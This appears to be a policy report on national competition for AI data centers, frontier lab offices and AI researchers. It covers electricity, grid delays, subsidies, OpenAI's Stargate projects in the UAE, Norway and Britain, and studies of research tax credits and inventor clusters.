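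Gulf governments offer capital, cheap electricity and strong political support, according to the Baker Institute (2026), a research center at Rice University. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. But the UAE needs American permission to import advanced chips. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), an agreement announced in May 2025 would let the UAE import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, alongside plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 made the region riskier. In March, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain.

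In Canada, Japan and South Korea, access to electricity probably matters more to data center builders than any subsidy. Canada has plenty of hydroelectric power. In the Kanto region around Tokyo, connecting a new data center to the grid takes more than five years. More than half of South Korea's power upgrade projects have fallen behind schedule in recent years, and one major transmission line to the Seoul area is eight years late.

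Brazil, which is outside the American alliance system, joined the bidding in September 2026 with a law that cuts taxes on data center equipment. High import taxes had made large data centers more expensive there than in neighboring countries, so the law mostly removes a disadvantage. Osmonbekov reports that electricity in Brazil costs less than half what it does in the United States, and that the country has a surplus. Carlos Barrera, who runs Atlas Renewable Energy, called the region an "attractive release valve" for American shortages. Barrera's company sells power, so this is partly a sales pitch. Barrera also said that Brazil needs more transmission lines to connect large data centers. So far, local demand has driven most data center growth in Latin America.

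### Which offers have produced running chips

| Place | Main offer | What was running by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Advance purchase of computing time | No gigafactories, though earlier programs built public supercomputers |
| United Kingdom | Growth zones | About 2 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds |
| France | Prepared sites | Some AI data centers, with a gigawatt-scale campus still planned in June |
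| India | Tax holiday | About 38,000 processors in a separate public program |
| UAE | Capital, power and fast decisions | Amazon data centers, with the first 200 megawatts of a large AI site due by the end of the year |
| Brazil | Lower taxes on equipment | Cloud data centers that companies built before the law |

Older public programs built the computing capacity that governments can clearly claim credit for. The EU's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany is one of the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). India's public program had deployed the equivalent of about 38,000 graphics processors by December 2025, according to the Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025). OpenAI's Abilene site had more than twice as many chips running by then.

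Of the countries bidding for data centers, the UAE is closest to getting a large AI site, its planned Stargate data center. The first 200 megawatts should start before the end of 2026, according to Data Center World's *The UAE's $25 Billion AI Gold Rush*, a promotional page for an industry event. That would be about 18 months after the announcement.

Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that the cloud company Nscale could not get enough grid power for a site in Britain billed as the country's largest AI supercomputer. Woollacott (2026) reported in *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans* that a new substation for data centers on Teesside, in northeast England, should open by the end of 2029.

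### One data center in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared locations by modeling the same 100-megawatt data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They assume the owner is a large technology company that pays with its own cash, fills the building with Nvidia GB200 chips, replaces them every four years and rents them out 70 percent of the time.

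For each year of a 12-year life, they subtracted construction, equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes from revenue. They discounted later years at 6 percent after inflation, then added a final value of eight times the data center's average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. For each country they averaged two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs gas turbines or engines on site until the connection arrives. The table shows how much each change takes off the American data center's value of roughly $10 billion.

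| Change to the American data center | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months later | $877 million |
| Opens a year later | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |
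| A hot climate raises cooling needs | $60 million |

The cost of delay comes mostly from discounting. At a 6 percent discount rate, receiving every dollar a year later reduces its present value by 5.7 percent (1 − 1/1.06), close to the 5.4 percent in the model. A company that needs a 10 percent return would lose about 9 percent. Frontier labs probably lose more than the model estimates, because chips that start earlier also help them build better AI systems and win customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this benefit but don't estimate its value.

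They also estimated each country's time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. The UAE takes about 22 months, the United States 24, the United Kingdom 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Most of the others take two to three years.

The ranking by value largely follows these times. The UAE comes first, about 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. If they took nine months less, the United States would come first.

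### Why a subsidy has to be large

Suppose a data center costs $5 billion, with $4 billion for computing equipment and $1 billion for the building, cooling and electrical systems. If the equipment is replaced every four years and prices stay the same, it will cost $12 billion over 12 years, and the building and its systems will make up about 8 percent of the total. A country that paid for half of the building and its systems would save the owner $500 million, which is less than a one-year delay costs in the model.

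Cheap land and labor do little to attract an AI data center. A government can offer more by cutting taxes on servers, as Brazil has, or on profits, as India plans to. Both are expensive, because servers are the company's largest cost and a profit tax cut applies to all its earnings.

However, the leading countries are close enough that an offer on that scale could change a company's choice. A one-year delay would put the United States behind Finland, India and Canada, so each must be within about $543 million of it. India's tax holiday could close most or all of its gap with the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say India would move ahead in an optimistic case.

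Electricity prices can also matter more than they do in America. British industrial power costs about three times as much as American power. If the loss keeps rising in proportion to the price, as it does in the model for smaller increases, the British price would cost the data center about $880 million. Waiting ten months longer for power in Britain than in America would cost less than $543 million. The electricity discount in Britain's growth zones could therefore attract more projects than the promise of a faster power connection. But a discount doesn't generate any electricity, so it can't by itself make the chips start sooner.

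### How far to trust the ranking

The UAE's lead depends heavily on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based much of their 22-month estimate on forecasts for it. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research group GovAI, compared a 100-megawatt data center in the two countries and found similar total costs. At the time, nobody had built one of that size in the UAE.

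The UAE estimate also excludes the war with Iran. In a short-war scenario, Phillips-Robins and colleagues add six months to construction, 10 percent to the costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. The UAE's value then falls to 1.7 percent below America's. In a longer war, with a one-year delay, 20 percent higher costs and a 1 percent premium, it falls to 7.8 percent below and the UAE drops to sixth place. Even the longer-war scenario could be too mild, because they cite war insurance priced at $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that buys one year of cover, it is five times the premium they assumed.

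The American estimates are based on more data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, had construction dates for 20 American projects. Those with on-site power took an average of 13 months to start operating, and those on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to estimates of 18 and 30 months because waiting times are growing and the database may favor fast projects. For other countries, they relied on a few projects and their own judgment, and describe their confidence as moderate to low.

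National averages also hide large differences within countries. New data centers can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, as long as in Germany. The first 147 megawatts at Abilene started up in 13 months. Colt opened a smaller data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

Time to power is measured only from when a project has its permits and a confirmed source of power. A country where approval takes years can therefore look faster than it is, and reforms that shorten planning may not improve its time to power. A developer in Britain would care about the time both before and after that point. One 720-megawatt project in Northumberland is expected to begin operating in 2030 and be finished in 2036.

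The model also assumes that chips earn the same revenue everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices in January 2026 and found that prices in most countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korean prices were 23 percent higher. Because revenue strongly affects value, South Korea's position could be much better than its slow grid suggests.

### When a subsidy makes the chips start later

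A company that moved a 100-megawatt project from a typical American site to a typical German one would start running its chips 18 months later. By the model's figures, Germany would have to pay the company about $877 million to make up for the delay.

India comes closer to being able to offset delays with tax breaks. Data centers there that rely on the grid take about 39 months to open, compared with 30 in the United States. A tax holiday worth more than $500 million would compensate a company for roughly a year's delay, so it could attract projects that would have opened nine months earlier in the United States.

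When one data center opens late, the world's computing may be delayed less than that building is. Companies usually install chips at the end of construction and can send them to another site if the first one is late. The world loses computing time only if no other site has room and power for those chips. Whether moving a project causes a delay also depends on which site the company gives up. A project that leaves Northern Virginia for India could open sooner, even though American data centers open sooner on average.

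Companies that have moved projects have mostly chosen places where they can build sooner. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of the German grid backlog, and Microsoft left a British project because its electricity supply was delayed. Companies bear part of the cost of delays, so they have reason to refuse a subsidy for a slow site unless the subsidy is very generous. Projects still go to slower countries, often because customers there need data centers nearby or must by law keep their data in the country.

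### When competition on speed brings chips forward

When a substation has no spare capacity, moving one data center up the connection queue only moves another back. Removing projects that nobody intends to build can help more. Developers often request connections in several places to see which comes first, so planners study and prepare for demand that may never appear. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center requests disappear when developers have to pay. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) reports in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* that Britain's connection queue fell from more than 700 gigawatts to 283 gigawatts after a reform. But Ofgem reported that 210 of the 340 projects with protected connection dates would have to change their date or connection point. A shorter queue leaves planners with less to study, but the remaining projects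 still need cables and substations.

Grid operators plan for the few hours of highest demand, so the existing grid has spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the United States and the EU could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers drew less from the grid 1 percent of the time. Epoch AI expects AI data centers worldwide to need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA estimate describes what is technically possible, and data center operators would need batteries, flexible schedules or backup sites to achieve it. Google has already agreed to cut its demand by up to 1 gigawatt at busy times in parts of the United States.

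Texas also lets new power plants connect before the grid operator has finished every upgrade, and limits their output if the lines are overloaded. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the rest of the country. Britain cut its average connection time by five years with a similar rule in 2010. But its grid operator has to pay the plants it switches off, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year.

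These rules can spread from one country to another, so competition on speed could bring data centers forward in several countries at once. It is harder to say how much of the reform comes from rivalry, because Britain also needs a faster grid for wind farms and factories and would probably have made some of these changes anyway.

### Turbines, transformers and chips

Faster approval helps less when equipment is scarce. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. If two countries both approve on-site gas plants quickly, their data center builders will order turbines from the same few suppliers.

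AI companies can still get turbines by outbidding other buyers. In the model, a one-year delay costs about three times as much as a doubling of the turbine price, so a company would gain by paying up to roughly four times the usual price to start a year earlier. Permits for on-site gas can increase AI computing even with a fixed number of turbines, because AI companies get some that would otherwise go to power companies and factories.

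Fuel cells and solar panels can partly replace turbines. Fuel cells arrive in three to four months but cost significantly more. Solar panels are cheap and easy to get but need a lot of land and batteries. One solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits are the main obstacle to powering data centers with solar. Where that is true, a government can increase the power supply by approving projects faster.

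Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between long-distance lines and users, are hard to replace, and manufacturers make the large ones to order. The wait in North America averages more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic, and can reach five. Data centers that run on their own power can avoid some of this wait, but any plan that depends on new substations can't. If allied governments all expand their grids at once, they compete for the same transformers, and the extra orders mostly raise prices until factories expand. Loans or advance orders for transformer factories would address the shortage if the factories lack money, rather than skilled workers or the special steel they need.

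Chip supply is the other limit. Suppose the world's chipmakers can supply enough accelerators in a year to fill 30 gigawatts of data centers, but only 28 gigawatts have power. Faster connections that add 5 gigawatts would bring 2 more gigawatts of chips into use and leave 3 gigawatts of data centers empty. If 32 gigawatts already had power, faster connections would add no computing capacity that year and would only help countries attract chips from one another.

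Evidence is mixed on whether power or chips were the main limit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem was power, not a surplus of chips. But TSMC and the memory makers had more orders than they could fill. Both shortages can exist at once, because some companies may lack power while others lack chips. The chip shortage probably canceled much of the worldwide gain from faster power connections in 2026, though those connections still helped companies that had chips waiting.

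The balance could change by the end of the decade. Chipmakers expect several new factories to start production around 2028, while projects such as the Teesside substation will not be ready until the end of 2029. TSMC checks its customers' power supply and probably takes it into account when planning its expansion. Reliable grid connection dates could therefore encourage it to build more, but new factories would take years to produce chips.

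## Where frontier labs put headquarters, research and computing

Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, researchers in London and Zurich, and much of its computing power on an Amazon campus in Indiana. Researchers can run experiments remotely, so a government can attract a lab's staff without getting any of its chips, or host the chips without gaining any control over the company.

The table covers six AI developers. The estimates of computing power are tentative and come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the hardware's peak speed. The entry for Mistral, a French developer, describes the first cluster it planned in 2025.

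| Developer | Home | Computing power at the end of 2025 | Main sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | About 1.7 million | Rented data centers, including Abilene, Texas |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | 1 million or more | About 500,000 in Indiana |
| Google DeepMind | London, with a Californian owner | Probably just under 2 million | Google's data centers |
| Meta | California | Part of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta's data centers and some rented ones |
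| xAI | United States, as part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly Memphis, Tennessee |
| Mistral | Paris | No estimate | A planned cluster of 18,000 newer Nvidia chips near Paris |

### Headquarters and legal home

No subsidy appears to have moved a frontier lab's headquarters from one country to another. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, came closest to changing countries, through a private sale to Google in 2014. Its researchers stayed in London, but control passed to California.

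In early 2026 Anthropic had more reason than most American labs to look abroad. After it refused to let the US Defense Department use its AI for certain purposes, President Trump announced that the department would stop working with the company, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. British officials then drew up proposals for Anthropic, including a larger London office and a second stock listing in Britain, according to National Technology's *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. Downing Street backed the plans.

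Anthropic expanded its London office but remained an American company. In October it filed for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO*).

A lab's legal home determines which government can restrict it. In June, White House officials signaled there was "zero chance" of exempting Britain from American restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models (Koopman 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Britain had no right to the models even though hundreds of Anthropic's employees work there. Moving the headquarters to London might not have freed Anthropic from American control either, since its largest computing site and its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, are American.

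### Research offices

By June 2026, American labs were taking record amounts of office space in London and squeezing local startups, according to Constantin (2026) in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*. Anthropic had more than 200 employees there and announced a new office for up to 800, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. The office is near those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company chose London for its AI talent, ambitious businesses and institutions that understand AI safety, according to Quinn at the technology news site Digit.

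Anthropic would probably have expanded in London without the British government's offer, though the offer came before the announcement and may have affected the office's size or timing. OpenAI expanded there the same spring, and it had no dispute with the Pentagon for British officials to exploit. It took an office for 544 people, to open in 2027, and planned to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Like Anthropic, it had about 200 people in the city at the time.

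Public money may have helped more slowly. Britain funds universities and its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and both add to the expertise that White praised. Another government could not match either of them in one round of bidding.

Anthropic's other foreign offices serve different purposes. The company announced plans for more than 100 new European jobs, most of them in Dublin and London, to support a growing number of European customers. It also announced a small research office in Zurich, led by the AI scientist Neil Houlsby. Anthropic probably chose Zurich more for the people there than for any incentive. In October 2026 it opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation, but it gave no headcount or investment figure, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin,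 2026). It was also expanding at home, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* (Petersen, 2026).

An office speeds up frontier research only if it brings in people who would otherwise have contributed less to it. A researcher who leaves a London startup or DeepMind for Anthropic's London office does not increase the number of AI researchers in the world.

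### OpenAI's Stargate sites abroad

In 2025 OpenAI announced projects in the UAE, Norway, Britain and Argentina as part of Stargate, its data center program, according to W.Media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026). The projects in the UAE, Norway and Britain have had very different outcomes.

| | UAE | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
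| First stage | 200 megawatts in 2026 | 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 | 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 |
| Main attraction | State-backed capital, electricity and fast decisions | Cheap hydropower and a cool climate | Growth zones with cheaper electricity and faster grid connections |
| Result | Two buildings complete in December 2026 | OpenAI signed no contract, and Microsoft took the capacity | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |

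Of the three sites, only the UAE's has stayed close to schedule. Its first two buildings, totaling 200 megawatts, were complete by early December, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). That was about 19 months after the announcement. The UAE's national security adviser controls the lead developer, the AI company G42, so the state is close to being both host and builder.

The UAE's offer also differed from an ordinary subsidy. The country agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Electricity and capital made the site attractive, but OpenAI could not have built it without US permission to export the chips.

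The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest of the five-gigawatt campus. Officials will probably spread it across several sites and are considering putting some buildings underground. They are also adding defenses against missiles and drones. G42 says work is progressing as planned, but the new design could still delay the later stages.

OpenAI wanted about half of a 230-megawatt data center at Narvik, Norway, according to Quartz (2026). In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI said it chose the country for its hydropower, cheap energy, cool climate and local industry, all of which Norway had without a new subsidy. But OpenAI never reached an agreement with the developer, the British cloud company Nscale, and Microsoft rented the capacity instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate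 in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reported that OpenAI now plans to rent computing at Narvik through Microsoft, which is cheaper for OpenAI.

The chips at Narvik will therefore run under another company's contract, though later than OpenAI had announced. Microsoft will start renting more than 30,000 of them in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that by September 2026 builders had started work on three buildings totaling 100 megawatts, which they plan to finish in 2027.

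### Why OpenAI paused in Britain

OpenAI blamed energy costs and British regulation for the pause of Stargate UK. The regulation was copyright law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The government wanted to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected, but it delayed the legislation after most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea. The Next Web puts British industrial electricity prices at more than four times those in the United States or Norway, a wider gap than the Carnegie paper reports.

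Expensive electricity was a disadvantage for the British project, but OpenAI also failed to sign in Norway, where electricity is cheap. The two decisions were reported within a week of each other. OpenAI, the customer for both projects, was cutting its plans. It had talked of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure spending and now forecast about $600 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* likewise suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the British decision.

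Copyright is a weaker explanation for the pause. Rules on training matter most where a company trains its models, and Stargate UK was meant to run models that were already trained. The Next Web argues that owning infrastructure in Britain could still expose OpenAI to British law. But OpenAI announced its larger London office a week later, so the legal uncertainty did not deter it from all investment in Britain.

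The original commitment was also weak. OpenAI had agreed only to "explore" renting the first 8,000 chips, according to its *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025). It apparently never visited one of the main sites before the announcement, according to Guardian findings reported in Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026). When the government counted the project as a success for its growth zones in September 2025, OpenAI could still drop it at little cost.

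### What the foreign sites are for

Stargate UK was for customers that need their data to stay in Britain, such as public services, banks and security agencies. If each chip used as much power as OpenAI's chips in Abilene, 8,000 chips would draw about 16 megawatts, and the possible later total of 31,000 would draw about 62 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that even 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training.

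The UAE site could be large enough. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI expects the site's first gigawatt to serve the UAE and perhaps users up to 2,000 miles away. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described it as enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Both descriptions are about serving customers, but the same chips could also run experiments.

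A site that serves customers can still help research indirectly. If OpenAI uses chips in Abu Dhabi to answer requests from Gulf users that it would otherwise have answered in Texas, it frees the Texas chips for training and experiments. If the site instead attracts users OpenAI would not have had, it frees no chips in Texas, though the new revenue could pay for more chips.

Either effect is small at first. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI's total capacity will reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so 200 megawatts would be 3 to 4 percent of it. OpenAI may also share the site with other users.

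Who uses AI chips can matter more for frontier research than which country hosts them. The five best-supplied frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest ran other language models, recommendation systems, image generators and other products. Frontier labs can therefore increase their computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. A government that reserves scarce chips for local companies and universities reduces the labs' share, which could slow frontier research slightly even as it increases AI use at home.

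Anthropic's recent dealings with Nscale, a British company, show that a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to where its chips are. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October the companies were discussing a second contract of the same size, according to *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026). Nscale's British site at Loughton, which Microsoft abandoned, might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s, according to *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (Slashdot, 2026).

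Anthropic has also signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for data centers in the United States, according to London Mercury's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which cites The Information. It rents all of xAI's first data center in Memphis and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. No allied government won any of these sites with an incentive.

### Gulf money without a Gulf site

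Foreign governments can also support a lab by investing in it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi with the government, state investors and energy companies, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, the whole round would pay for five to seven months of compute, and the Gulf funds would provide only part of it.

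OpenAI can spend shareholders' money wherever chips can start running soonest, while a data center subsidy usually has to be spent in the country that provides it. OpenAI's cuts to its spending plans also suggest that it is short of money, unlike Google and Microsoft. Public investment in OpenAI could therefore add more to frontier research than a tax break on a foreign data center. But a public fund that expects a good return may only replace a private investor, and because chips are scarce, some of OpenAI's extra computing would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

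### Has public money created a frontier lab?

The five developers with the most computing power all grew on private money. DeepMind was the only one to begin outside the United States.

Abu Dhabi's publicly funded Technology Innovation Institute is the clearest example of a model developer that would not exist without a government. It released the Falcon models in 2023, and one of them led a popular ranking of openly available models for a time, but Falcon did not reach the frontier. In 2025 the UAE chose OpenAI as a partner for its largest AI cluster, though it also kept developing its own models.

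Three researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, Europe's best-known candidate for a frontier lab, in Paris in 2023. The French state investment bank Bpifrance has invested, but most of the money has been private. In 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML provided €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion funding round. Mistral would probably exist without public money, and American companies may have done as much as that money to make it possible by hiring researchers in Europe. Its first planned cluster, with 18,000 chips, was less than a fifth the size of OpenAI's Abilene cluster as of December 2025.

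Europe as a whole had little computing power to offer such a company. The EU had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute. The two estimates use somewhat different measures, but a European lab that rented all of the EU's high-performance AI compute would probably have had less than half as much as OpenAI.

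The EU's planned gigafactories would narrow that gap but would not necessarily create a European competitor. OpenAI submitted expressions of interest in joining groups that wanted to build them.

Asian governments have divided their support among several developers. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams, including LG and SK Telecom, to build national models with government help in getting chips. The models were meant to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Japan has paid part of its developers' computing costs since 2024 through a program called GENIAC. India's public program had the equivalent of about 38,000 graphics processors, shared among many users. If each processor counts as one H100, that was roughly 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

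A developer with less computing power can still stay fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI describes openly available models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as not too far behind in quality. A nationally backed lab could build a similar model, which would be useful to its country and which no foreign government could switch off. To speed up frontier AI, however, the lab would have to discover methods that the leaders lack or push them to move faster. So far, public money has mostly paid for developers that follow the frontier labs.

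### Warnings about leaving

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the proposed AI law. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and OpenAI stayed. By mid-2025 it had agreed to provide ChatGPT to secondary schools in Estonia, an EU member, and was trying to join the gigafactory program. The European projects it later gave up or paused were in Norway and Britain, which are outside the EU.

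Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Altman's warning as part of a wider argument that companies use international competition to resist regulation. Abiri also argues that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. However, much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. The expansion in London fits the argument about investment, but labs could also have gone there because that was where the researchers were.

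A company's warning that it may leave can work even if it stays, because the government may change its plans to keep it. OpenAI's statement about Britain tied any restart to regulation and energy costs, which gives ministers a reason to act on both. Whether a warning worked is therefore hard to judge from the company's location alone. Companies can also punish a market without moving any staff. In 2024, for example, Meta decided not to give the EU access to a new model that could process images, and blamed unclear rules.

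The record suggests that warnings about data centers deserve more attention than warnings about headquarters or research offices. Microsoft gave up Loughton over electricity, and OpenAI withdrew from Narvik before signing anything, so neither abandoned a working site. Closing a London research office would harm a lab much more, because many of its researchers could take jobs at a rival a few streets away instead of moving to California.

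## Competing for researchers: visas, pay and research tax credits

Governments can compete for researchers by helping their employers, for example with research tax credits that make it cheaper to run a laboratory in one place than another. They can also help researchers directly, with visas, relocation grants and lower income tax. The tax credits offer better evidence on how much competition increases total research and how much it only moves research between places, because American states have competed with them for four decades.

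### What research tax credits add

Minnesota introduced the first state research tax credit in 1982, and by 2006, 32 states had one. Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, used differences between the states' credits to study company-funded research from 1981 to 2004. For each state and year, Wilson calculated the after-tax cost of a dollar of research, then averaged that cost across the other states, giving nearby ones more weight. Wilson then estimated how a state's research spending responded to its own cost and to the cost in other states.

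| A 1 percent fall in the cost of research | Long-run change in the state's research spending |
|---|---|
| In the state itself | +2.5% |
| In nearby states | −2.8% |
| In all of them at once | −0.2%, with a 95% range of about −0.9% to +0.4% |

A state that raised its credit rate by one percentage point could expect 3 to 4 percent more research in the long run. If the other states raised theirs by the same amount, the gain disappeared.

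The evidence that tax credits attract research is stronger than the evidence that they add none to the total. Wilson's narrow range for the total comes from a version of the model that controls for national conditions with a steady trend and GDP. Another version estimates a separate national effect for each year, which guards better against events that coincide with tax changes. Its 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 4.5 percent to a rise of 2.2 percent, too wide to settle whether credits add research overall.

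Knoll, Riedel and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-border effects of R&D tax incentives*, found the same pattern between countries. They followed multinational companies in Europe from 2000 to 2012 and counted their quality-adjusted patents by where the inventors worked. When the tax cost of research fell by 1 percent in one country, a company's patents there rose by about 1 percent, and its patents elsewhere fell by about as much. The effect remained when they compared companies' sites within the same country and year, so national conditions can't explain it. It disappeared when they randomly reassigned sites to companies. But multinationals can move research more easily than single-site companies, so the result may not apply to other companies.

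Not all the research agrees. Knoll and colleagues cite a study of twentieth-century American patents that found no sign that companies moved research for tax reasons. A conference presentation by Raabe, Riedel and Voget (2023) reported that one country's research incentives spread useful knowledge to others, though relocation counteracts this. World research spending could therefore stay the same while the knowledge it produces changes.

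Research tax credits probably do less for frontier labs than for the companies in these studies. Wilson assumed that companies owed enough tax to use the credits, but a lab that is losing money gets nothing until it owes tax, unless the government pays the credit in cash. American credits also cover some equipment rental, so they may partly subsidize chips for a lab that rents most of its computing. When chips are scarce, much of that money goes to their sellers. The number of experienced AI researchers is also nearly fixed in the short run, so a credit on wages mostly raises pay.

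### Why it matters where a researcher works

A researcher's output depends on colleagues, equipment and employer, whereas a server does the same calculations in Texas and in Finland. Moving researchers can therefore change how much the world discovers, even if their total number stays the same.

Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, used European patent records to follow inventors who moved between the EU and the United States. After moving, they filed 33 percent more patent applications a year than similar inventors who stayed. The collaborators they left behind filed 16 percent more than inventors whose own collaborators had not moved. Some of the gain may reflect timing, because employers tend to recruit people whose output is about to rise. The 33 percent covers moves in both directions, so a larger American cluster can't fully explain the gain. Many people probably moved to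 jobs that suited them better.

Enrico Moretti (2021) used American patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to estimate how cluster size affects inventors' productivity. Comparing each inventor's output in larger and smaller clusters, he found an elasticity of 0.0676, which means that an inventor in a cluster twice as large produces about 5 percent more patents. He calculated that spreading American inventors evenly across cities would reduce the country's annual patents by about 11 percent.

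Larger clusters might have more patents because they attract better inventors or because local subsidies increase both cluster size and patenting. Moretti ran two tests to rule out these explanations, but according to Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, both were flawed. One followed inventors who moved but didn't use the change in cluster size that the move caused. The other relied on growth in the number of inventors in other cities, but a coding error made it compare different cities instead of the same city over time. After Wiebe corrected the tests, neither showed a significant effect.

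Clusters may still have an effect despite Wiebe's corrections, because errors in the records of who moved could hide one. Wiebe's other corrections, reported in *Moretti replication published in AER*, show a stronger link between cluster size and patenting in the largest clusters than Moretti found, but also fewer citations for patents from large clusters.

Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, offer separate evidence that inventors make their neighbors more productive. They studied 9,178 moves between 1977 and 2009 by American inventors in the top 5 percent for patents. To isolate the effect of these moves, they used only the part of migration that state income taxes predicted. One more top inventor raised patenting by local inventors by 6 percent, and by 4 percent among those who had never worked with the newcomer or for the same employer.

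These averages cover 716 areas, most of them small, and they can't apply to the largest clusters. Local inventors in the area around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, filed about 4,300 patents a year, so a 6 percent gain would mean 260 extra patents a year from a single arrival. Murata and Nakajima measured the gain where inventors arrived, and the places they left may have lost something similar.

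### One move in each direction

If Moretti's elasticity is right, each researcher in a cluster of 10,000 produces about 17 percent more than one in a cluster of 1,000. The table sets the yearly output of a researcher in the smaller cluster at 100.

| Change in yearly output | Researcher moves from large to small | Researcher moves from small to large |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher who moves | −17 | +17 |
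| Everyone else in the large cluster | −8 | +8 |
| Everyone else in the small cluster | +7 | −7 |
| World | −18 | +18 |

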